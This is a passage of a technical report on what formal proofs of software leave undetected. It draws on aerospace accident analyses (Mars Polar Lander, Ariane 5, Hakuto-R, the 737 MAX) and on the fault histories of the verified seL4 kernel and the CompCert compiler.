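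Both calculations assume that coding faults are exactly what a proof removes, but the individual cases show that this is only roughly true. One of the 15 code corrections in the JPL data adjusted a timeout, the period a program waits before giving up. If the specification had contained the same unsuitable value, or had not mentioned the timeout, the code would have met the specification and the proof would have succeeded. The right values have to come from knowledge of the spacecraft. Lutz had already found that faults in conditions and limits were especially dangerous, with 73% of them safety-related.

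A proof attempt might have exposed some of the "missing requirements". In three of the 11 cases, a rare situation led to an overflow, where the software had more data than it had room for. In one of these, two redundant units failed, the messages filled a queue, and the computer restarted. Someone trying to prove that the queue never overflows would have needed an upper limit on the number of messages. They would have had to show that the limit holds even when both units fail, write code to handle a full queue, or assume that the two units never fail together. The first two would have prevented the restart. The third would have let the proof succeed and left the fault in place, but the assumption would have been written down, and an engineer who knew the hardware could have objected to it.

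Lutz's recommendations, which are consistent with this pattern, include adding formal specifications to those in ordinary language, identifying hazards early, and writing requirements for "defensive design", such as checking inputs and handling overflows. A defensive-design requirement states what the software must do under abnormal conditions, so that this behavior can be proved. Such a requirement would not have fixed the solar panel problem, but it might have dealt with the full queue.

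More recent records might show whether the mix of faults has changed, but they are hard to get. A contributor commenting in January 2025 on Shape of Code's *Example of an initial analysis of some new NASA data* (2025) described the data as NASA's first public fault data in many years and said that such data had been extremely difficult to obtain. The studies above cover missions that launched between 1977 and 2003, along with one whose records run to about 2009. Programming languages and tools for finding coding mistakes have changed a good deal since then. If those tools now catch more coding faults before launch, the share of faults due to requirements and assumptions will have risen even without the use of proofs.

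## Accident reports and collections of incidents

Accident reports describe failures that caused a loss, while most entries in a defect database describe problems that engineers caught or recovered from. Accidents are far fewer, but an investigation board can spend months on one and publish the requirement, the program logic and the test history together. A reader can then ask whether a proof would have prevented the loss. The main weakness of this evidence is hindsight bias, because everyone who sorts accidents by cause already knows how they ended.

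### Fifty-five incidents

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, categorizes 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. In each one, software behaved unexpectedly and caused deaths, the loss of a mission, an interruption of service or a close call. About nine in ten involved spacecraft, launch vehicles, aircraft or missiles. Two NASA teams collected the cases over two years and answered the same questions about each.

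| Question | Yes | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Could additional code have averted the problem? | 22 | 40% |
| Was it an ordinary programming or computer-science error? | 10 | 18% |
| Was it beyond what the project could reasonably have known? | 9 | 16% |

The teams did not trace any of the incidents to a compiler, a programming language, a development tool or an operating system. This fits Barwise's view that people understand computers much better than the environments computers work in. This evidence isn't conclusive, since investigators who can't recover a wrecked computer may miss a compiler fault.

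Prokop doubted that requirements errors account for the 40% and therefore outnumber programming errors by two to one, because "software requirements are in practice far less detailed than could have been written". In 2007, for example, the computers of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment. Someone could have written a requirement about the date line, but Prokop asked whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

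There are other reasons to distinguish absent code from requirements errors. Code can be absent even when its requirement was written, as happened on Mars Polar Lander. A requirement can also be wrong when no code is absent, if it specifies harmful behavior and the program implements it. Extra code can sometimes make up for a failure that began elsewhere. When a SpaceX rocket failed during a 2015 launch, a command to open the parachutes might have saved the Dragon capsule it was carrying. Prokop counts the missing command as absent code, although the rocket had already failed.

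In Prokop's table, all nine incidents that the teams considered unforeseeable are among the 22 with absent code. In the other 13, or 24% of all incidents, the project could reasonably have anticipated the need for the missing code. These are the best candidates for requirements errors that better work would have prevented. Another 24 incidents (44%) involved neither absent code nor an ordinary programming error. They include mistaken commands from operators, wrong values in data files and faulty program logic, and Prokop left their root causes for later study.

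### The same accidents under different labels

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined five losses from the 1990s and attributed a much higher share to requirements. Leveson concluded that in every case except perhaps one, the software had done what its requirements called for and the requirements were wrong. The possible exception was a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage, which put a military satellite into a useless orbit after an engineer mistyped a constant. All five accidents also appear in Prokop's table.

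| Accident | Leveson | Prokop |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 (1996) | Wrong requirements | Programming error |
| SOHO solar observatory (1998) | Wrong requirements | Absent code |
| Titan/Centaur (1999) | Typing error | Programming error, in data |
| Mars Climate Orbiter (1999) | Wrong requirements | Wrong data |
| Mars Polar Lander (1999) | Wrong requirements | Absent code |

Mars Climate Orbiter is doubtful evidence for Leveson's conclusion. Software on the ground supplied thruster data in pound-seconds where the navigators expected newton-seconds, so the numbers were wrong by a factor of 4.45 and the spacecraft flew too low into the Martian atmosphere. Leveson reports two explanations for the mismatch. The journalist James Oberg wrote that JPL had never specified the units, which would make this a specification error. The developers wrote that the interface specification did require metric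 units, but when they replaced an equation from an earlier mission, they did not notice that it contained a conversion factor. *Bugs in the Space Program* (Easterbrook, 2005) also gives newton-seconds as the specified unit.

If the developers are right, this was an implementation fault, and a proof against a specification that included the units would have exposed it. Testing did not expose it because the hand-calculated expected results contained the same error.

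Leveson also complained that several investigation boards had blamed the software without looking closely at how it was developed. For such accidents, an outsider often can't tell whether a programmer misread a good specification or followed a bad one.

*Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* also states that software usually fails by following a specification that is wrong for the situation, rather than by breaking down. It cites Leveson for this claim and Prokop for the importance of missing code, while Leveson's general claim about aerospace accidents draws on Lutz's study of Voyager and Galileo. The three works therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The earlier studies compared in the review attributed only a minority of spaceflight failures to software, between 3% and 33%, with most figures close to 10%.

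*Out of Control*, first published by the UK Health and Safety Executive in 1995, analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and placed the primary cause of 15 (44%) in the specification. It attributed five (15%) to design and implementation, seven (21%) to changes made after the system had entered service, and the other seven to installation, operation or maintenance. The sample is small, and the systems contained valves and relays as well as software. The report also uses "specification" broadly, to include what people need as well as what they wrote down.

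The official accounts of individual accidents are more useful than these totals, because they show what the written specification asked for.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause remains uncertain, but the review board concluded in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* that the engines had probably shut down too early.

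Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two touchdown readings in a row from one leg as a landing. It then had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal touchdown. In tests, these false signals typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any that lasted 20 milliseconds or more produced two readings in a row. The software stored the touchdown result and did not clear it when the signal stopped. At 40 metres, it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the touchdown position. A sensor that had given a false signal earlier read correctly and passed the check. The software then read the stored result and shut down the engines, and the lander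 would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

One of the system requirements should have prevented this. It stated that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the engineers later changed to 40. They left this requirement out when they transferred the system requirements to the software requirements document. The remaining clauses required the software to reject a sensor that indicated touchdown twice in a row when the check began, and to report a landing after two such readings from any good sensor. They did not limit when those two readings could occur. The faulty software met these clauses, so an attempt to prove that it met the software requirements would very likely have succeeded.

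Restoring the missing sentence might not have been enough, because someone would have had to decide what "use" meant. Let t₄₀ be the moment when the lander reaches 40 metres. One possible translation is

shutdown at time t ⇒ t ≥ t₄₀

The faulty software satisfies this, since it never stopped the engines above 40 metres. A better translation is

shutdown at time t ⇒ some sensor gave two touchdown readings in a row between t₄₀ and t

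The faulty software violates this stronger version of the requirement, so the proof would have failed. An engineer who knew about the false signals would have seen why it mattered. But as the JPL board pointed out, the original requirement did not explain what it was meant to guard against.

Some people on the project knew about the false signals, which had appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, a group of engineers reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. To prove that the engines would keep running until the lander was on the ground, they would have had to assume that two touchdown readings in a row meant that a leg had landed, and the sensor engineer could have told them that this was false.

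A test could have found the fault too. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and registered nothing. The team corrected the wiring and did not repeat the test. An engineer testing the next lander discovered the fault after pressing a touchdown button too early, releasing it, and then seeing the engines shut down prematurely. The fix was a single line that reset the stored result. The missing line fits Prokop's category of absent code, but it could also be described as forgetting to reset a variable, which most programmers would call a coding mistake.

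### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 with almost no changes.

The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this made it possible to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function after lift-off, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

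During alignment, the program converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always stayed within this limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds into flight. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, shut down a fraction of a second later. The main computer then wrongly interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

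The developers had considered this kind of overflow and identified seven variables that might cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because they believed those values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. This was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4.

Whether a proof would have caught the problem depends on what the engineers set out to prove. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception (an error detected while a program is running) by reporting it, saving a record of it and shutting down the processor. The software did this, so a proof limited to this behaviour would have succeeded.

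Many verification tools also demand a proof that arithmetic cannot overflow. With h for the number to be converted, the engineers would have had to show that

−32,768 ≤ h ≤ 32,767

The code does not guarantee this, because h depends on how the rocket flies. The proof would work only with an added assumption that limits horizontal velocity. That assumption would have been true for Ariane 4 and false for Ariane 5, but the proof would have been the same for both rockets.

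A proof attempt would at least have put the limit in writing. Lions and the board noted that the specification did not list the restrictions that resulted from how the developers had written the software, and they thought such a list would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. An engineer would still have had to read the assumption and check it against the new rocket's trajectory, which the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements and specification. Of the three spacecraft losses examined here, this is probably the one that a proof attempt had the best chance of preventing.

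The designers also based the shutdown rule on the assumption that exceptions would come from random hardware faults, in which case a healthy backup could take over. According to the board, they regarded software as correct until it was shown to be faulty. A proof could easily have strengthened this belief, since engineers who have proved that an overflow cannot happen will naturally blame the hardware when one does. The board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down.

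Under the E, S ⊢ R test, the main error was a false assumption about the environment, although Lions and the board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors". Prokop's label for Ariane 5, a programming error, is the hardest to defend. Prokop answers "no" to the question about absent code, yet the developers could have prevented the overflow by adding the protection they had given the other four variables.

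### Hakuto-R

On 25 April 2023 the software of Hakuto-R, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace, rejected a correct sensor reading, whereas Mars Polar Lander's software had accepted a false one.

As the lander approached its landing site, it passed over the rim of a crater, and the altitude measured by its sensor rose sharply by about 3 kilometres. According to ispace (2023), the difference between this reading and the software's own estimate exceeded the allowed limit, so the software classified the sensor's values as abnormal and stopped using them. SpaceNews reported that the software registered a landing while the lander was still 5 kilometres above the surface. The lander later ran out of fuel and fell.

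ispace explained that the developers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if a reading was far from its estimate. A natural specification would require the filter to reject any reading that differs from the estimated altitude by more than a fixed amount. By the company's account, the software did this, so a proof against that specification would have succeeded. The error was in assuming that a large difference always meant a faulty sensor. Anyone trying to prove that the altitude estimate stays accurate would have had to assume that the terrain never rises or falls too abruptly for the filter, and could then have checked this assumption against a map of the approach path.

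The company had not made that check in its simulations. Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused by a crater* attributes the failure of the safeguard to gaps in the simulated landing sequence, and TechPlugged's *ispace* adds that the company changed the landing site after the critical design review, a formal examination of the finished design. As with Ariane 5, the software ran in conditions it was not designed for. A proof remains valid when a project moves its landing site, even if its assumptions no longer hold, so somebody has to recheck the assumptions after every such change.

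Prokop counts Hakuto-R as a case of missing code. More code could certainly have helped, such as a rule for accepting the sensor again if its readings stayed consistent, but removing the filter would also have prevented this particular crash. The filter wasn't a foolish idea, though, because altitude sensors do cause trouble. ispace's next lander probably crashed in June 2025, and the company's investigation identified a problem with an altitude sensor, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*.

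An engineer who had studied only the Mars Polar Lander crash might ask for software that distrusts surprising readings, while one who had studied only the Hakuto-R crash might ask for software that trusts them. Each requirement looks obvious after the crash that prompted it, but could cause a crash like the other one if the engineer applied it without asking what else could produce such a reading.

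### The Boeing 737 MAX

Faulty sensor data also contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If its specification required it to respond to that sensor, a proof would have confirmed that it did. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it, an assumption about users that no proof of the code could test. Prokop puts these accidents among the nine that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen. That classification is hard to accept, because sensors fail often enough that engineers routinely ask what an aircraft will do when one does.

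### Hindsight and missing reports

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave readers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than did readers who were told no outcome.

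The bias is simple in the case of accidents. After any accident, anyone can write a requirement that the software must safely handle the conditions under which it happened. The original documents will almost always lack that requirement or state it less specifically. An investigator who looks for a missing requirement will therefore find one after nearly any accident, including one that began with a broken valve or a typing error. Prokop's study is open to a similar bias, since it includes incidents in which people could or should have written the software differently "in hindsight". The category of unforeseeable incidents is an attempt to correct for this, but the judgements about what was foreseeable were also made after the incidents.

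Documents from before an accident offer better protection against hindsight. The requirement that would have helped Mars Polar Lander was in the system requirements years before launch, and Ariane 5's partners had agreed before the flight to leave out the trajectory data. The evidence on Hakuto-R is weaker because, although the Moon's terrain was already well mapped, the public account of what the developers considered comes from the company after the crash.

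The investigator's profession can also affect which causes are found. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* repeats an observation that systems engineers tend to find causes in systems engineering and metallurgists in metallurgy. An expert in requirements may be just as inclined to find causes in requirements. The same review notes that launch companies are reluctant to publish details of their failures and that some organisations do not announce their launches. Nobody knows whether the unpublished accidents have the same mix of causes as the published ones.

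The largest gap in accident reports is that they leave out the accidents that verification prevented. If a team verifies a flight program and the spacecraft then crashes because of a false assumption, the investigation board will write a long report about the assumption, but nobody will write one about the coding faults that the team removed, even if any of them could have destroyed the spacecraft.

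These collections cannot show whether verified software fails less often, because they list failures but not successful flights. Prokop's table also does not record which programs, if any, had been formally verified.

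## The records of seL4 and CompCert

The most direct evidence about the failures that remain after verification comes from programs that engineers proved correct and other people then used and tested for years. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert C compiler are two such programs with long public records. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. A C compiler translates C programs into instructions for a particular processor. Most of the faults that people later found in seL4 and CompCert were in code the proofs did not cover or in descriptions of the machine that the proofs assumed were correct.

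### seL4's chain of proofs

A team at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, completed the central proof in 2009. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof connects three descriptions of this kernel: an abstract specification, an executable specification and the C code itself. The abstract specification states what each operation does. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype, also states how the kernel does it and with which data structures.

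The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, meaning that it allows no behaviour that the abstract one forbids. They then proved that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, illustrates the difference between the levels. In 2009 the abstract specification let it choose any thread (a running piece of a program) that was ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing. This rule was too weak to exclude a useless kernel that always chose the idle thread. The executable specification excluded it by requiring the scheduler to choose by priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns.

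Later proofs extended the chain up to the requirements and down to the machine code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes proofs that the abstract specification prevents programs from changing data (integrity) or learning it (confidentiality) without authorisation. These proofs belong to the step E, S ⊢ R, and people can judge both requirements at a glance. An automatic tool also compares the C code with the machine code that an ordinary compiler made from it, and where the comparison succeeds, nobody has to trust the compiler.

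The team had to change the specification to prove confidentiality. If a specification lets the kernel choose freely between two threads, an implementation could base the choice on a secret and still refine the specification. A program that noticed which thread ran would then learn something about the secret. Removing such free choices and updating the proofs took about 18 person-months.

seL4 runs on several types of processor, and not every version has the whole chain. According to seL4's 2025 list of caveats, the machine-code check was available for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V processors. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, announced in August 2026 that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Nobody has verified the version in which one kernel manages several processor cores, though Proofcraft is working on proofs for a simpler arrangement with a separate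 kernel on each core.

The abstract specification had about 4,900 lines in 2009, a third of the length of the C code when both are written in the proof assistant's notation. This leaves much less to read for anyone who wants to check the kernel by reading, but it is still far longer than Smith's one-sentence specification of a milk round.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still be wrong:

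- Assembly code: about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a consistent initial state.
- Hardware: the processor behaves as the formal model predicts.
- Hardware management: the operations that manage the processor's caches and its store of address translations are correct and do not affect the kernel's behaviour.
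- Virtual memory: the kernel's own memory accesses behave in the standard way. The team proved the conditions it thought necessary for this, but no checker confirmed that the list of conditions was complete.
- Devices: no device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.
- Side channels: the hardware model includes every route by which information can leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

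The project also assumes that its logic is consistent and its proof checker works, but considers the items above much more likely to cause problems. It must also trust the compiler wherever the machine-code check is unavailable.

### Faults that the proof work exposed

The two papers give the same counts for the original correctness proof. The first proof compared the two specifications, and the second compared the C code with the executable specification.

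| Activity | Faults or missing limits | Changes to make the proof easier |
|---|---|---|
| Early use, before the C proof | 16 in the C code | none |
| First proof | about 250 in algorithms and design | about 250 |
| Second proof | 144 in the C code | 54 in the code, 44 in the specifications |
| Second proof | 34 limits missing from the specifications | none |

The proof exposed 144 (90%) of the 160 faults known in the C code by the end. This share slightly overstates the proof's advantage over other methods, because the other 16 were found in student projects and while engineers adapted the kernel to another processor, and neither activity was a systematic search. Most of the 144 were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or code that someone had forgotten to update. In one, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to mean that no interrupt was active, but the code checked for zero.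 Klein and colleagues note that many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

The first proof exposed more faults than the second, and they were deeper. They typically involved missing checks on what a user program supplied, or operations that disturbed the kernel's data partway through. This is evidence that proof can correct the formal descriptions above the code as well as the code itself. But the first proof compared two formal descriptions of one kernel and could expose only disagreements between them, so the 250 faults don't mean that the team found 250 misunderstandings of what users need.

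It could do so because the kernel's developers wrote the prototype behind the executable specification, while the verification team wrote the abstract specification "semi-independently". This partly meets De Millo and colleagues' demand for independence.

The last row of the table covers cases where the team changed the specifications to fit the code. This can copy the code's mistakes into the specification, but here the additions were real limits that users needed to know, such as the largest identifier the kernel can use for an address space. The Ariane 5 inquiry board had regretted the lack of a list of such limits.

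The confidentiality work came after the code was proved correct, and it exposed a different sort of problem. The kernel was behaving as specified, but one program could still learn about another through many channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team changed the scheduler to close one channel and dealt with the others by stating how users must configure the system. Here a proof against a higher-level requirement did what McCarthy had hoped, although it also left users with new duties.

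### More than fifteen years of use

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in its verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing, use and deployment. Nobody has found an integrity violation in that code since the integrity proof either. Over the same period, people found small defects in each area the project lists as unverified in the verified kernels (hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code), as well as defects in entirely unverified configurations.

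This count covers only implementation faults. It would still be zero if the kernel did something its users did not want but the specification required. This is one reason the project still tests verified code.

The count leaves out one fault that could crash verified kernels. Programs can ask seL4 to perform maintenance on the cache, a small, fast store that holds copies of recently used memory. To do so, a program presents a capability, a token that authorises operations on a particular piece of memory. According to the notes for seL4 16.0.0, released in July 2026, a program could present an outdated capability for memory no longer mapped to any address. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised an error inside the kernel and the whole system crashed. The fault affected earlier versions for 32-bit Arm processors, including verified ones.

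The 2009 paper had stated that the kernel can never crash as long as the assumptions hold. One assumption was that cache operations have no effect on the memory of the C program, which Klein and colleagues said was true only if the kernel used the operations correctly. They suggested adding assertions about correct use, which the proof would then have to establish. An assertion that the memory was still mapped would very probably have exposed the fault.

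In an earlier fault of the same kind, a program could ask the kernel to discard cached data for memory that the program was only allowed to read. A developer explained on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel permitted this but the hardware did not, so the kernel halted. Both times the proof was sound, but M in the notation M, P ⊢ S was false.

The mistakes in the unverified configurations were more ordinary. The release notes for version 13.0.0 of seL4 (2024) describe a kernel crash caused by dereferencing a null pointer. The developer explained on the mailing list that the bug affected only multicore Arm configurations, since verification would otherwise have found it. Another bug, in the virtual machine support for x86 processors, lasted from seL4 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 and could break the isolation between programs.

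These last two were in code that nobody had verified, so they are not residual failures, but they are useful for comparison. The same project wrote and tested both the verified and unverified configurations, and people found implementation faults only in the unverified ones. The comparison is imperfect because multicore code is harder to write and the developers may have taken more care over code that they knew would be verified.

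A better comparison became available in 2026, when Proofcraft finished the first functional-correctness proof of seL4's configuration for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent and less urgent programs share a processor. The project already supported this configuration and had described it as generally stable. According to the release notes for seL4 16.0.0, proof work uncovered a number of the issues fixed in that release. The code had been in use before the proof began, so ordinary testing had missed these faults.

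Release 17.0.0 concentrated on unverified configurations and on code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic, an AI company, reported a number of the issues, according to seL4's announcement. The result fits the earlier pattern, but it adds little to the evidence that the verified code is free of faults, because an audit aimed at unverified code will find its faults there.

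There are also signs of needs that the specification did not meet, though the project does not record them as defects. To keep information from flowing between groups of programs, seL4 gives each group fixed periods of processor time. Until 2026, developers had to set this timetable when they built the kernel, and it could not change while the system ran. Proofcraft says this made information-flow control hard to use in practice. A system might, for example, need long periods while it starts up and short ones afterwards. Version 15.0.0 lets a system switch between timetables. In this report's terms, the old specification was too strong, but the project lists the change as a new feature.

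Developers can also expect more from the kernel than it is specified to do. According to seL4's caveats, before reusing an address space for a different security purpose, developers should delete all the old capabilities to the memory that was in it. The kernel does not do this automatically, and an old capability keeps some of its authority. A developer who assumes otherwise can build an insecure system even though the kernel works as specified.

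### Timing and speculative execution

When two programs share a cache, the time one takes to read from memory can reveal whether the other recently used a related part of the cache, and so something about what it was doing. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, uses this case to explain timing channels. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that became public in 2018, use a related effect. Processors save time by carrying out some instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. If it does not, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache.

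seL4's functional specification does not mention how long a memory access takes, so a kernel can satisfy it perfectly and still leak information this way. The confidentiality proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. It assumes that the hardware model includes all relevant channels, and seL4's list of assumptions says plainly that this is known to be false. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an archived explanation by the group behind seL4, warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

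Spectre is therefore not a failure of the functional proof, but it would be wrong to tell a bank that confidentiality has been proved without mentioning such attacks. seL4 offers some protection against Spectre and Meltdown on Intel-type processors, but the 2025 caveats list later attacks for which it has no specific defence.

Researchers are trying to extend seL4's proofs to cover timing. Their approach, time protection, adds mechanisms to the kernel that stop programs from affecting each other's timing through shared hardware. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) explains that the existing proof shows that the C code and the prototype behave alike, but not that they touch the same memory addresses. An extra read that changes no result doesn't affect functional correctness, but it can leave a trace in the cache, so the proof has to cover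 the addresses as well.

### CompCert and six CPU-years of random programs

Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, decided against compiling seL4 with CompCert in place of separately checking the machine code. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that Heiser could not be certain the two projects' formal definitions of C agreed. If they differ, each proof can be valid while the two together guarantee nothing about the finished kernel.

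CompCert's theorem guarantees that a translated program has the same observable behaviour as the original, provided that the compiler succeeds in translating it and the original runs without undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour is anything for which the C standard prescribes no result, such as reading past the end of an array. Because the theorem covers only successful translations, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The theorem therefore rules out silent mistranslation but does not guarantee that CompCert will be useful.

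Researchers at the University of Utah tested that promise with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs designed to avoid undefined behaviour (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

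Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also miscompiled some programs at first. In one test, a function checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the comparison came out false in code compiled by CompCert 1.6, as happens when a compiler converts −1 to a very large positive number. This fault and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the program for the verified part of the compiler. CompCert's main developer, Xavier Leroy, responded partly by extending the proof to cover such conversions.

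Two further faults came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits the instruction has for it. The formal model left out this limit on the assumption that the assembler, the program that turns assembly code into machine code, would reject any number that was too large. The assembler did reject it, so nobody received wrong code.

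After that, the researchers tested the version then in development for about six CPU-years (the work of one processor running for six years) and by early 2011 had found no wrong code. But they had found wrong code in each of the commercial compilers within a few hours. This is close to the ideal comparison between verified and unverified systems, because the compilers do the same job and the researchers tested them with the same tool.

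John Regehr, one of the Utah researchers, later ran another two million random programs through newer versions of the compilers and again found no wrong code from CompCert. The rival compilers made only one error between them, but Regehr had switched off their optimisations, which make programs faster but cause many compiler faults. Leroy replied that Csmith had found several cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. These are failures for the user, but they do not violate the theorem.

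The programs Csmith generated in 2011 contained no floating-point numbers, text strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. The researchers also describe it as poor at finding departures from the C standard, because it mainly tests the middle of the compiler, where the optimisations are.

### The overwritten register

Monniaux and Boulmé, who work on an extended version of CompCert, took the opposite approach. They examined every part of the compiler that the theorem depends on and collected the faults that developers had fixed there. The most instructive fault involves registers, the few storage locations inside a processor.

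When a program calls a function, the processor puts the return address, where the program should continue afterwards, into a register. If the function calls another function, the second call overwrites that register. The first function therefore saves the address in memory at the start and restores it at the end. A function that calls no others doesn't need to do this, so many compilers omit the step to save time.

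For some tasks, such as copying a block of memory, CompCert's verified part produces a single pseudo-instruction, which unverified code later replaces with several real processor instructions. Those instructions need registers for their intermediate results. The formal specification lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction overwrites, and the proof relies on that list.

On three types of processor, some of the lists were incomplete. In some cases the missing entry was the register that held the return address. Suppose someone had then changed CompCert to skip the saving and restoring on these processors. A function that calls no others but contains such a pseudo-instruction would run as follows (the addresses are invented).

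| Step | Register according to the specification | Register on the processor |
|---|---|---|
| The program calls the function | 4000 | 4000 |
| The pseudo-instruction runs | 4000 | 12 |
| The function returns | program continues at 4000 | program jumps to 12 |

The optimisation in the middle column is correct, and a developer could have proved it. The checker would have accepted the proof, but the compiled program would have jumped to a meaningless address. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that this did not happen, because CompCert used the optimisation only on PowerPC, and only in part. As far as they could tell, none of the incomplete lists ever led to wrong code.

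The audit's term for this, "specification error", is reasonable, but the incomplete list misdescribed what other code does to the machine, not what a user wanted. In the notation M, P ⊢ S, it belongs to M, like seL4's assumption about the cache.

A fault in CompCert's memory-copy operation produced wrong code without any warning from the compiler, assembler or linker. The unverified code that expands this operation has to check whether two of its values share a register, because writing one would then destroy the other. This check was wrong on four types of processor. Programmers can request the operation directly, and the compiler also uses it automatically to copy data structures.

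Most of the other faults in the audit were equally mundane. For one rarely used instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the compiler printed the operands in the wrong order. In the extended version, the printing code wrote "and" where it should have written "nand", the opposite operation. The front end also implemented an obscure detail of the C standard incorrectly, so an array declared to have the same size as another got three bytes instead of four.

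Some false statements in the model seem to have done no harm. For example, CompCert assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, which is untrue of any real computer. A verified optimisation could therefore delete a programmer's check for failure, but Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did.

They found no problem in the verified parts and traced none to the proof checker, Coq, although its users had been finding about one critical bug in it per year. They thought such a bug very unlikely to do harm, because someone would have to trigger it by accident while proving something false and notice nothing odd. They recommended testing the printing and expansion code systematically and checking the model of each processor against the actual processor. A later paper on their work, *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, Gourdin and colleagues, 2023), likewise argues that verified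 software may still need extensive testing.

### Programs in more than one file

A fault in CompCert 2.4 is harder to classify, because the code that caused it did have a proof. Most large C programs consist of many files. The compiler translates each file separately, and a linker joins the results. CompCert's original theorem covered only programs compiled as a single unit.

Researchers in Seoul found the fault while extending the proof to separately compiled files. In their example, the first file sets a variable x to 1, writes 0 through a pointer, and prints x + x. The second file makes the pointer point to x, so the program should print 0. The compiled program printed 2 because CompCert, analyzing only the first file, wrongly treated x as unaffected by the write through the pointer.

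Csmith was unlikely to find this fault, since each of its programs was self-contained. The theorem was true, but it did not cover programs in several files, which is how most people build large programs. This is the clearest case in either record of a specification that was too narrow for its users. Leroy corrected the fault, and version 2.7 extended the theorem to cover such programs.

The same researchers found a false axiom, a statement that the proof used without justification. Under this axiom, certain helper functions, including one that converts fractional numbers to 64-bit integers, always work correctly. But a program could define its own function with the same name. In their example, the program's version always returned 3, and CompCert used it to convert 5.0 to 3. C reserves names of this form for the compiler, so few real programs would do this.

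### What kind of evidence this is

Both records support the claim that proof removes implementation faults. The proof of seL4 exposed 144 of them in the C code, and nobody has reported one in the verified code since. A tool that found wrong-code errors in every other compiler tested could not find any in CompCert once Leroy had dealt with the early faults.

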